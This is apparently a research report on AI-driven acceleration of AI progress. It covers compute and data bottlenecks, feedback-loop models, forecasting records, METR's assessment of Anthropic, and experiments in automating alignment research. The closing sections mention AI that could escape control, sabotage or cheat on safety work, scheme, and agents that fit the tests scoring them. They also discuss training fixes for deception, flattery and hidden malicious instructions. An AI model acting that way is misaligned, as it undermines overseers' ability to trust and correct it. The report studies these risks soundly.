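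Even if compute becomes a bottleneck, AI researchers may still speed up software progress a lot. Tom Davidson, in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, considers a formula in which neither labour nor compute can fully replace the other. With one commonly used setting, an unlimited supply of AI researchers would make software progress about 30 times as fast. A reader objected that the ratio of researchers to compute has already changed enormously without either becoming a hard limit, which suggests that the maximum speed-up is even higher. Davidson agreed in the comments, but thought the objection was weaker if only experiments near frontier size matter.

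Training runs might need more compute as well. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) describes an extreme case in which better algorithms help only until they match the compute available for training. AI researchers could then go on inventing algorithms, but no existing machine would be large enough to exploit them. The paper cites evidence that pre-training efficiency has improved about 2.5-fold a year at frontier scale and only 1.5-fold at small scale, so the benefits of real algorithms probably also depend partly on scale.

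### Data

Better algorithms still need training data. Chan and colleagues report that the supply of internet data is growing too slowly to support even the current rate of progress beyond 2028. People may also struggle to write useful examples for AI that is better than they are. Developers have partly solved these problems by training models on problems whose answers a computer can check. The model makes many attempts and learns from the ones that succeed, so it produces its own training data.

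This works well in mathematics and programming, and in much of AI research, where an agent can change code and measure whether it runs faster. It works less well in biology, where a test may take weeks in a laboratory and give an ambiguous result. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, warns against treating progress on checkable tasks as progress in everything that self-improvement requires.

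Cunningham and colleagues think a "narrow" acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one. In a narrow acceleration, AI would quickly get better at writing software and improving algorithms, but improve slowly at most other work. That would change the order in which dangers arrive. AI's hacking ability could rise quickly, because hacking depends mostly on skills that computers can check. Abilities that need laboratory data would improve more slowly, which would leave more time to build vaccine factories. But the delay might not last, since Cunningham and colleagues note that a narrow system might discover a way to learn from far fewer examples, which would quickly make the progress broad.

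### Tasks that resist automation

The work that AI cannot speed up limits the pace of research, just as it limits vaccine production. If people still have to do a tenth of the work, research can go at most ten times as fast. If AI takes over half of that tenth, the limit rises to twenty times. Automating the same amount of work makes less difference early on, since going from 50% automated to 55% raises the limit only from 2 to about 2.2 times. The last tasks to be automated therefore raise the limit most, and the feedback loop could strengthen abruptly as research nears full automation.

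*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models efficiency gains and capability gains separately. Efficiency gains let a developer run more AI researchers on the same chips, which adds labour to tasks that AI can already do. Capability gains shrink the share of tasks that only people can do. Since research needs all its tasks done, a developer cannot make up for a missing skill by running more copies of a model that lacks it.

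The result most favourable to an explosion comes from *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek, 2026), which studies several feedback loops together. Better software speeds up research on both software and hardware, better hardware does the same, and economic growth pays for more of each. As Cunningham and colleagues summarise it, loops that are too weak on their own can be strong enough together. For example, a software loop with 60% of the strength it would need alone and an economic loop with 50% would together pass the threshold. Chan and colleagues report the paper's conclusion that fast enough automation of both software and hardware research could in principle cause an explosion even if some tasks remain hard to automate. But this is a result about what is possible, and nobody has good data on which tasks will stay hard to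 automate or for how long. A loop that runs through factories and investment would also be slower than one through software alone.

Judgement is the part of AI research most likely to be hard to automate. Salvaggio describes a study in which AI agents worked on the research questions from unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026, a leading AI conference, and the papers' authors graded the results. The agents handled the engineering, but they were poor at deciding what evidence would settle a question and kept pursuing approaches that had clearly failed. But Chan and colleagues cite work in which models were sometimes better than human experts at predicting which research ideas would succeed. Choosing among ideas may be easier to automate than recognising, halfway through a project, that the approach is wrong.

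Uneven automation could also produce a burst of progress that soon ends. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of the low-level programs that carry out calculations on a chip. If these programs already run at 50% of their maximum speed, AI can at most double their speed. Progress might look explosive while AI works through such problems, then slow down when the remaining ones require a different kind of research.

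### Long training runs

The 17-month example doesn't account for training time. A frontier training run can take three months or more, but the ninth doubling in the example takes about two weeks. If the doubling times kept shrinking at the same rate, software quality would become infinite after about 19 months.

Ord is not sure that anyone in the field literally expects quality to become infinite in a finite time, and he traces the problem to the assumption that every improvement feeds back at once. In reality each trip around the loop takes some time, which he calls the generation time. If the generation time can't fall below some minimum, only a finite number of trips fit into any finite period and each adds a finite amount, so quality never becomes infinite. For quality to become infinite, the trips would have to shrink towards zero quickly enough. For example, if the first took two years,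 the second one year, the third six months, and so on, infinitely many would fit into four years. With a minimum generation time, growth might speed up while the trips were getting shorter, then settle at a faster but constant rate of doubling.

Even if each new model takes at least three months to produce, AI research could still become dangerously fast. If the AI workforce in the worked example improves only once every three months, research reaches tenfold speed after roughly 27 months instead of 17. The extra ten months would be valuable to anyone building defences.

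Developers may also be able to shorten the wait between AI generations. Forethought's *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* points out that better algorithms have historically made training runs and experiments more efficient, so both could get progressively faster. Developers can also keep improving an existing model through post-training instead of training a new one from scratch. It is unclear how much either method can shorten the wait. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026), a survey of self-improving AI, cautions that a larger gain in one generation does not necessarily make the next one arrive sooner. Ord suggests requiring frontier developers to report their generation times, which would show whether they are shrinking.

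### When the loop would sustain itself

AI does not have to automate all research before the loop matters. Cunningham and colleagues ask when there would be a self-sustaining acceleration, meaning that AI progress keeps getting faster even if developers add no more people or compute. Their test multiplies three quantities:

(return to research) × (effect of AI capability on research effort) × (effect of better algorithms on AI capability) > 1.

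The return to research plays the same role as r, except that it covers compute as well as labour. Cunningham and colleagues put it at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research resources have both roughly tripled each year. This is less favourable than Ho and Whitfill's figure. If labour and compute together have a return of 1, labour alone should have a lower one.

They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one scale. Doubling the efficiency of algorithms adds about 4.5 points. With a return of 1, research effort has to double for the next doubling to come just as quickly, so those 4.5 points must make research about twice as productive, or roughly 15% more productive per point. For example, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to make the company's research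 at least 15% more productive.

So far the gain appears to have been smaller. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI made engineers more productive at all. In 2026, Anthropic's staff estimated that AI made them four times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues think this estimate is very likely too high, but even if it is right, productivity rose by only 9% per point. The loop would then have a little over half the strength required.

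But that is an average over 16 points, and the gain per point is probably rising. Cunningham and colleagues observe that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. Their figures also suggest that one point of capability is worth about as much as running 15 to 30% more AI researchers. If a company spends half its research budget on AI researchers, a point would raise its total research effort by 7.5 to 15%. To cross the threshold, the company would therefore have to spend at least half its research budget on running AI, and perhaps all of it. The estimate behind this range is old, but it shows why spending on AI labour is worth watching.

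Ord adds that no single measurement can show whether an explosion has begun. A result above 1 might come from a burst that soon ends, and a result below 1 might rise as AI takes over more tasks. He recommends also watching how the number changes over time.

### Naam's case against an explosion

The technology writer Ramez Naam expects very rapid AI progress but no intelligence explosion soon. *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (Naam, 2026) estimates that the feedback loop of AI improving AI would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself. Naam argues that AI is already superhuman at some narrow tasks, but that real research is harder than the benchmarks on which it does well. Ideas also get harder to find, so developers have needed exponentially more resources just to keep up the pace. Much of the help from better AI may therefore go into preventing a slowdown. If an explosion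 were near, Naam would expect to see progress speeding up, and he sees no sign of it.

Naam's estimate is far more pessimistic than Cunningham and colleagues' calculation, in which the loop is too weak by a factor of less than two. Much of the gap could come from how far one trusts Anthropic's staff, who reported a fourfold gain in productivity. Technical workers in a METR survey, which Cunningham and colleagues also cite, put their own gain at 1.4 to 2 times. With that range and the other numbers unchanged, the loop would be about 3.5 to 7 times too weak, which overlaps with Naam's estimate. People are poor judges of how much AI helps them, so a randomised trial that gave similar research teams models of different ability would be much better evidence than either survey.

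Naam observed in September 2026 that progress was not accelerating. Salvaggio reports that in November METR estimated, with substantial uncertainty, that Anthropic's models had improved about twice as fast over the past year as before, mostly because of AI assistance. If that estimate is right, it weakens one of Naam's arguments, though progress can double in speed without becoming self-sustaining. The most useful figures, which developers have but the public does not, would be how much developers spend on people, on experiments and on running AI researchers, and how each amount has changed. Naam also says that better data is needed, and acknowledges that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he could be doing the same.

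Even a feedback loop too weak to sustain itself could shorten the time available for protection. In Cunningham and colleagues' model, if the people and compute devoted to research keep growing at a steady rate, a loop with a fraction s of the strength needed to sustain itself eventually makes progress 1/(1 − s) times as fast as it would be without the loop. Naam estimates that fraction at between a tenth and a fifth, which would make progress 11 to 25% faster. At half the needed strength, progress would be twice as fast, and at nine tenths it would be ten times as fast. Ord likewise warns that a constant tenfold speed-up would bring many of the dangers of an intelligence explosion, because the world would go through a decade of AI progress every year.

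## Whether AI is advancing faster than forecast

AI improved faster in 2025 and 2026 than most forecasters had predicted, but more slowly than those known for predicting the earliest dates had expected. The pace may now be rising because AI does more of the research, but most of the public evidence on this comes from one company.

### The forecasting record

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), the writer Benjamin Todd scored several groups' predictions against the 18 months of progress up to October 2026. He concluded that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most, and that AI experts had done better but still expected too little. Company leaders were the main group to be too optimistic, and only slightly. What they promised within six months usually took six to 18 months.

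Todd joined a forecasting panel in August 2025 and made some of the same mistakes. The table compares a few predictions he examined with the results.

| Who predicted | What | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Todd | Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | 32% by the end of 2026 | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| Todd | Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
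| Most forecasters | Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours in April 2026 |
| Superforecasters | Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Over 1,000 AI researchers | AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | about 2054 | September 2026 |

The researchers in the last row answered a December 2024 survey that gave the Millennium Prize problems as an example. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI solution to one of these problems, on the equations of fluid flow. Todd had estimated a 7% chance of such a result by the end of 2027.

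Todd gives two reasons for underestimating the pace of progress. AI had begun to improve faster in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody knew whether that would last, so Todd often chose a forecast halfway between the old trend and the new one. Todd also misjudged how test scores rise. Doubling from 2% to 4% is as big a step as doubling from 10% to 20%, so a model's score can seem stuck near zero for a long time and then climb very quickly.

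The forecasters were more accurate about AI's economic effects. Most expected no large change in output or employment by now, and there has been none. This is roughly what Narayanan and Kapoor would predict, since they expect new abilities to spread slowly. But automating AI research depends much more on what AI can do inside a few companies than on how widely everyone else uses it.

Some forecasts overestimated the pace of AI progress. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), in *AI 2027*, described how AI might automate its own development and reach superintelligence during 2027. They considered 2027 the most likely single year, though their median dates were later. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, checked the scenario's numbers for 2025 and found that AI had progressed at about 65% of the predicted pace. By July 2026, with more data, they had raised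 that estimate to about 75%.

That average covers very different results. The best score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software repairs, was 74.5% in mid-2025, below the scenario's forecast of 85%. OpenAI's revenue slightly beat the forecast. On the length of coding tasks, AI was either exactly on pace or a third behind, depending on the comparison, because the graph that Kokotajlo and colleagues originally published contained an error.

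The scenario appeared in April 2025, and the takeoff it describes begins 21 months later and ends after 33. At 65% of that pace, the 21 and 33 months become 32 and 51, so the takeoff would run from about December 2027 to July 2029. Anyone who had prepared for the original dates would have been ready about a year early, which is a fairly minor mistake compared with expecting in 2054 a result that arrives in 2026.

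Nikola Jurkovic's essay *Orienting to 3 Year AGI Timelines* (2024) put the median date for artificial general intelligence (AGI) at around the end of 2027, but in February 2026 Jurkovic also moved that date back, to the end of 2029. Several of the people who had expected AGI soonest were pushing their dates back in early 2026, but within nine months some of the best known of them had moved their dates earlier.

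### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The main reason was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. A METR team equivalent to about two and a half full-time people spent eleven weeks at the company. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for analysing data.

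METR's access was limited. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that METR saw scores for models Anthropic had not released, but neither requested nor received permission to try them. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its compute between capabilities and safety. One member of the METR team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed that member's work.

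METR's main measure was Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined benchmark score. METR estimated that scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. If that is right, Anthropic made nearly as much progress in one year as it would have made in two at its earlier pace.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the unreleased models continue along the steeper line, which rules out the possibility that Anthropic made a single leap with Claude Mythos, a larger model from spring 2026, and otherwise progressed as before. From the public models alone, one could still argue for that possibility. The data may instead fit a leap followed by faster growth. When the commenter dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph in *dprkay's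 Shortform*, a leap followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate also matched the points quite well.

The confidence interval also makes the result look more precise than it is. Brinsa notes that the interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed other choices, such as the assumed distribution of task difficulty, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well. An estimate of 1.1 would leave almost nothing to explain. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. Either Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or the company tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

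METR therefore relied on more than the index. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them. The restriction to well-specified tasks matters because a company could double its progress on problems with clear answers and gain much less on open-ended work. It is easily lost when the estimate is repeated. AP (2026), for example, reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier.

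METR also guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, though it thought factors other than AI had probably mattered a lot in late 2025. Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, and now tried far more ideas. AI could not yet make major contributions to the most important parts of training on its own, but researchers described early signs that this might change.

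### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's report, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Anthropic explained that publishing such information could help other developers go faster. That is a serious reason for anyone worried about speed, but it leaves the public able to examine the graph of test scores and not the reasons for the 80% figure. METR acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal.

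Anthropic's public risk report in August acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI but put it at less than twofold. An unpublished version, which METR was allowed to read, gave a central estimate just below twofold, according to Brinsa, and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated from numbers in that version that one indicator implied a 1.97-fold speed-up. Both versions may be accurate, but without the details left out of the public one, a minister would get quite a different impression of how close the company was to its own threshold.

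In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

### Whether AI caused the acceleration

The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist offers a simpler explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024). In 2024 OpenAI introduced reasoning models, which it trained by reinforcement learning (rewarding successful attempts) to work through a problem before answering. Its models' scores on the Epoch index then began to rise about twice as fast as before. Nobody credited AI research assistants with this speedup, because they were not yet good enough. The scores of Anthropic's models sped up in a very similar way in late 2025, having shown no such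 change in 2024. Perhaps Anthropic got the same benefit a year later. If AI assistance had added a second acceleration, the best models in the industry should now be improving about four times as fast as before 2024, and nostalgebraist sees no sign of that.

This would also help explain why METR's estimate fell to 1.4 with all developers included. The cause also matters for future progress, because a company can catch up only once, while help from AI could keep growing. The explanation does not refute METR, which saw internal evidence that nostalgebraist did not, but METR cannot show that evidence to doubters.

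Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, accepts the acceleration but credits AI with less than half of it. If AI lets researchers test twice as many ideas, their employer has good reason to buy more compute for the tests. Tadepalli uses a formula in which software progress is proportional to

labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45.

If AI doubles the effective labour and the company doubles its research compute to match, progress doubles, but the extra labour alone would have raised it by only 46%. METR's finding about training compute does not settle how much of an acceleration comes from labour alone, because experiments use compute too. Arguably, some of the gain from the added compute should still be attributed to AI, since the company bought it to keep up with the AI labour. Even so, an acceleration that needs ever more chips is easier to limit than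 one that needs only better software.

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but not on this assessment, takes METR's conclusion as given and estimates how much faster Anthropic's researchers must be working. AI progress comes partly from larger training runs, so if better software alone doubled the overall pace, software must be improving two to three times as fast as before. Software progress needs both labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, software progress rises only with the square root of the speed-up in labour, so researchers must be working four to nine times as fast. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, which raises the estimate to perhaps ten times.

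Informal polls at Anthropic seem to support this. Staff said the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast on average, though METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. Other estimates from the same year were much lower. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reports that in August Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*, thought AI made programmers at such companies about twice as fast, with the gain doubling every five months. At that rate, they would be about 2.5 times as fast by November. Another researcher, Ryan Greenblatt, had privately estimated a speedup of 1.7 times for all research labour.

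These numbers are inconsistent. Outsiders may have badly underestimated how much AI was helping at Anthropic. But anyone who doubts a tenfold speed-up can instead infer from Cotra's calculation that AI did not cause most of the doubling.

### Task lengths and the other developers

METR's other main measure is the time horizon, which is how long a skilled human takes to do the tasks that a model completes 50% of the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (20 November 2026) that the time horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. It was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on newer, harder tasks with checkable answers.

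Time horizons have grown very quickly, but they do not clearly show a new acceleration in 2026. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis from early in the year, had already put the growth at about tenfold a year (doubling every 3.6 months), compared with about threefold before 2024. It predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027. So far growth has not slowed or obviously sped up, although the comparison is rough because METR changed its tasks in between. Steady growth across the industry since 2024 fits nostalgebraist's explanation at least as well as METR's.

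The time a task takes people is an uneven measure of how hard it is for AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models, and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Progressing from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier than progressing from 30-minute tasks to 5-hour tasks, though both are tenfold increases. This makes recent growth in the length of tasks AI can do more impressive than it seemed, and earlier growth less so.

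Companies' records of their own work give lower figures. *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (OpenAI, November 2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed, without help, 46% of their assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models. OpenAI's agents therefore succeed about half the time on tasks that would take a person a few hours, while METR finds that public models succeed half the time on tasks of up to a day or more. Real research often lacks an answer that a computer can check, which probably explains part of the difference. People may also assign harder tasks as the agents improve, so the success rate could understate their progress.

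Ramez Naam, who doubts that an intelligence explosion is near, makes this gap his main argument. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) finds that, for tasks AI completes 80% of the time, the task lengths extrapolated from METR's chart are 33 times those inside OpenAI and 41 times those inside Google. He puts the ratios for the original *AI 2027* scenario at over 110.

A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so if real work merely lagged behind the benchmarks, the delay would be about a year and a half at METR's rate. That would be useful to anyone building defences, but it would not be a reason to think the trend is wrong. But Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal task lengths grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations did. If the gap keeps widening, benchmark trends will be a poor guide to when AI can take over research, though four months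 of data are not enough to tell whether it will.

Google DeepMind reported in October that its own AI progress had not significantly sped up (Decrypt, *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, October 2026). AI wrote most of its production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, but its Gemini 4 Argon model scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more compute and investment in its organisation.

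A few weeks later the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, seemed to disagree. *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, November 2026) reported that, in an interview published on 29 November, he called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, a major factor in recent gains. Both statements could be true, since AI may do a great deal of the work while only making up for ideas getting harder to find. But Kavukcuoglu gave no measurement to compare with the company's index, and company leaders benefit from appearing to be ahead.

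One leading developer seems to have sped up about twofold, another has agents that are quickly getting better at real research, and a third measured no significant change. They measured different things, and only Anthropic let outsiders examine its internal figures at length. A comparable study at Google DeepMind would show whether Anthropic is ahead of a general trend or is an exception.

### How one report moved a forecast

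The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes some of the people behind *AI 2027*, revised its dates several times in a year. Its *AI Futures Model* (December 2025), a new computer model, put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model had. The group's dates then moved earlier again. The table shows the dates by which Kokotajlo and his colleague Eli Lifland each gave AI a 50% chance of reaching the point where a leading company would rather lose its human programmers than stop using AI to write code.

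| Forecast made | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| April 2026 | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

In April, Kokotajlo and Lifland shortened the doubling time they assumed from 5.5 months to 4 and 4.5 months, because recently tested models had continued METR's fast trend. Kokotajlo had also thought that AI would need to complete three-year tasks reliably before it could replace programmers, but he lowered this to one year because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*). Such a change rests on personal judgement, although it can move the forecast date by many months.

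In August the group added two methods of estimating the date, one based on how much AI speeds up programmers and the other on company revenue. All three methods gave similar answers, but the forecasters remained very unsure. Lifland's 80% range for automated coding ran from June 2027 to October 2070.

Five days after METR published its assessment, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. They mean AI that a company would choose to use without human researchers rather than have the best human researchers work without AI. In August, even Kokotajlo, who expected the earliest dates, had put the chance of this happening by the end of 2028 at only 50%. The group said METR's report was the biggest reason for the change.

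Lifland and colleagues first estimated how much AI was speeding up AI progress overall. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before and AI causes 80% of the extra 0.9, AI accounts for about 0.7, which agrees with their estimate of a 1.7-fold acceleration. Their model simulates many futures under different assumptions. Less than three months earlier, even the version with Kokotajlo's assumptions had given under a 4% chance of that much acceleration by November 2026. Lifland and colleagues then kept only the simulated futures that matched METR's estimate, and in half of those the superhuman AI researcher arrived by February 2027.

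Keeping only the matching futures treats METR's estimate as if it were certain. Suppose instead that METR would report a figure this high 80% of the time if it were true, and 10% of the time if it were false. Starting from a 4% chance, the probability that the figure is true rises to

(0.04 × 0.8) / (0.04 × 0.8 + 0.96 × 0.1) = 25%.

These error rates are invented, and 4% may have been much too low to begin with. But they show that a surprising measurement can be a good reason to change your mind a lot, even if you shouldn't fully believe it.

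Lifland and colleagues also used methods other than the filtered model. Extending the recent rate of progress gave July or September 2027, extending the productivity gains that staff report gave mid-2028, and extending Anthropic's figures on how many research tasks it has automated gave late 2027. Each of these estimates depends largely on data from Anthropic or its employees, so their rough agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent methods would be. If Anthropic is catching up with a change that OpenAI made in 2024, or if its staff overrate the help they get from AI, several of the estimates will be wrong in the same direction.

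Other forecasters changed their estimates less. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50% and worried that some people were overreacting. He also asked why a METR graph had surprised people when Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing fast internal progress for months.

### How much warning there has been

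Close observers had several hints before November. In a May review, METR (2026) objected that Anthropic's case for low risk had overlooked the possibility that progress could accelerate substantially before AI fully automated research. Mowshowitz notes that six weeks earlier, in its documentation for a new model, Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times. Yet Greenblatt had expected only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, so the hints had not persuaded even well-informed specialists.

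The delay in recognising a change matters as much as the size of the change. If METR is right, Anthropic's progress sped up around October 2025, and the public got an independent estimate thirteen months later. Part of that delay was unavoidable, because a few months of scores cannot show a new trend. But Anthropic's staff were using the unreleased models and seeing their scores well before outsiders learned of them. The time available to prepare was therefore already passing while most governments had little reason to think anything had changed.

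The time left depends on which extrapolation is right. Counting from METR's report, there would be three months if a superhuman AI researcher arrived in February 2027, ten if it arrived in September 2027, and about twenty if it arrived in mid-2028. A licensing office that takes 18 months to set up, started on the day of the report, would open in May 2028. That would be in time only for the last of these dates, unless dangerous abilities followed many months after the AI researcher. If Naam is right, there are years to spare. The evidence from Anthropic is too narrow to decide between these cases, but it makes the shorter timelines much harder to dismiss than they were in the summer.

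## Using AI to speed up safety research

The main technical hope for getting through a fast takeoff safely is that AI will speed up alignment research as well as capabilities research. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), describes one feedback loop in which AI helps build more capable AI, and another in which people use the AI they have to get better at making the next generation safe. If only the capabilities loop speeds up, alignment will still depend on a small number of slow human researchers. Carlsmith expects them to run out of time unless the problem turns out to be easy or developers hold back capabilities development.

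Carlsmith suggests aiming for AI that can safely do all the intellectual work of alignment research at least as well as the best human experts. This should be easier than aligning a superintelligence directly, because anyone who could build an aligned superintelligence could also build this less capable system and then use it to help with the remaining alignment work. People could continue to supervise the less capable system.

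The plan depends on four conditions. AI has to be able to do the research, and people have to be able to tell good research from bad. The AI must not spoil the work, for example by cheating or sabotage. Developers have to give the work enough AI labour, compute and time. Carlsmith thinks there is "a real shot" at this but that failure at any point is plausible. If each condition had an independent 80% chance of being met, the chance of meeting all four would be about 41%.

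### Unequal speed-ups

Even if the plan works, safety research may speed up less than capabilities research. Suppose a safety programme would take five years without AI, and 20% of it (one year) can't be hurried. If AI does the other four years of work ten times as fast, the whole programme takes 1.4 years, which is only about 3.6 times as fast. The table shows how long a five-year programme would take with other shares of slow work.

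| Share that cannot be hurried | Rest runs 10 times faster | Rest runs 100 times faster |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 8.7 months | 3.6 months |
| 10% | 11.4 months | 6.5 months |
| 20% | 16.8 months | 12.5 months |
| 40% | 27.6 months | 24.4 months |

The same limit applies to capabilities research. If slow work makes up 20% of both programmes, they still finish together. But if it makes up 5% of capabilities research and 20% of safety research, safety research finishes eight months after capabilities research. Faster AI slightly increases this delay, to nine months at a hundredfold speed-up.

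Nobody has measured these shares. Capabilities research has to wait for training runs and experiments, but Carlsmith points out that alignment experiments often need much less compute, so in that respect safety research could speed up more. If ordinary pre-training produced models that scheme, meaning they covertly pursue goals of their own, though, researchers might have to repeat pre-training in many different ways, which would be very expensive.

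Other parts of safety research look slower. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner warn that some failures may appear only when an AI agent works for days, and that researchers may need many such runs to observe them reliably. Researchers also can't test a new model until it exists. Human review takes time too. Carlsmith suggests letting the research continue while people check it, and interrupting it only when they find a problem. That saves time, but more work may depend on a mistake by the time someone notices it.

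### What automated researchers have done

Carlsmith expects that any AI able to escape human control could also do expert alignment research, partly because it would eventually have to solve the alignment problem for itself. If so, there would probably be a period when AI could do this research while people were still in control. That period could be short in a fast takeoff, so it matters how much of this research AI can already do.

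Some of the best evidence comes from an April 2026 experiment at Anthropic. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the open research problem of how to train a strong model when its only teacher is a weaker one. People will face this problem if they have to supervise AI that is smarter than they are. A small language model took the place of the human supervisor. It judged, often wrongly, which of two chatbot answers was better, and a model about eight times its size had to learn from those judgements.

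The score measured how much of the gap between teacher and student a method recovered. Suppose the teacher is right 60% of the time, and the student would be right 80% of the time if it learned from correct answers. If the student reaches 75%, it has recovered 15 of the 20 points, which is a score of 0.75.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached 0.23. Nine Claude agents, working in parallel and sharing their findings, reached 0.97 in five days, using 800 hours of agent time at a cost of about $18,000. Several of the agents' methods took directions the researchers had expected to fail.

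The comparison somewhat favours the agents. They could submit answers for scoring as often as they liked, so some of the improvement may have come from fitting the test. They also had far more working hours than the two people. And the researchers gave each agent a different direction to explore. When they didn't, the agents converged on a few ideas and progressed more slowly.

The results transferred only partly. Wen and colleagues tried two of the discovered methods, unchanged, on new tasks. The best method succeeded at judging both mathematics and computer code, while the other succeeded only at mathematics. They then used Anthropic's own training systems to train Claude Sonnet 4 with a method that had earlier scored 0.78. The gain was half a point, too little to distinguish from noise. They suspect they had not drawn out the model's own judgements well enough, but they also observe that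 the agents tend to find methods that exploit the particular data and models they work on.

In August, Chen and colleagues tried a broader set of problems. They gave Claude Opus 4.8 agents ten alignment failures to fix, including deception, flattery and obeying malicious instructions hidden in a document. For each failure, five agents had up to 48 hours to find better ways of training a small open model. A separate program scored each method on three to five safety tests and rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's other abilities. For all ten failures, the top method also improved results on a test the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger.

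Chen and colleagues also asked 28 experienced safety researchers for ideas, giving them up to eight hours. The agents found a better method for all seven failures that the researchers worked on, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favored the agents, because the researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas, and the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts. But an agent cost about $4 an hour in model use, while a researcher cost $150 an hour. Starting the agents from human ideas made no difference, although human directions had helped in April. The newer agents used a better model and began by surveying the literature, and either change could explain the different result.

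The training that produced these improvements may also have made the models worse at following detailed instructions. Their scores fell in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. Each drop was small enough to be noise, but the check could reliably detect only drops larger than about 11 to 13 points.

The test most relevant to a takeoff used a slightly weaker model to align a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 had about 60 hours to improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not received most of its alignment training. The early version's score on an automated audit rose to 65%, against 72% for the version Anthropic released. Sonnet 5 needed only about 2,400 training examples. However, it was optimising for the same audit that produced the score, so 65% may overstate the improvement.

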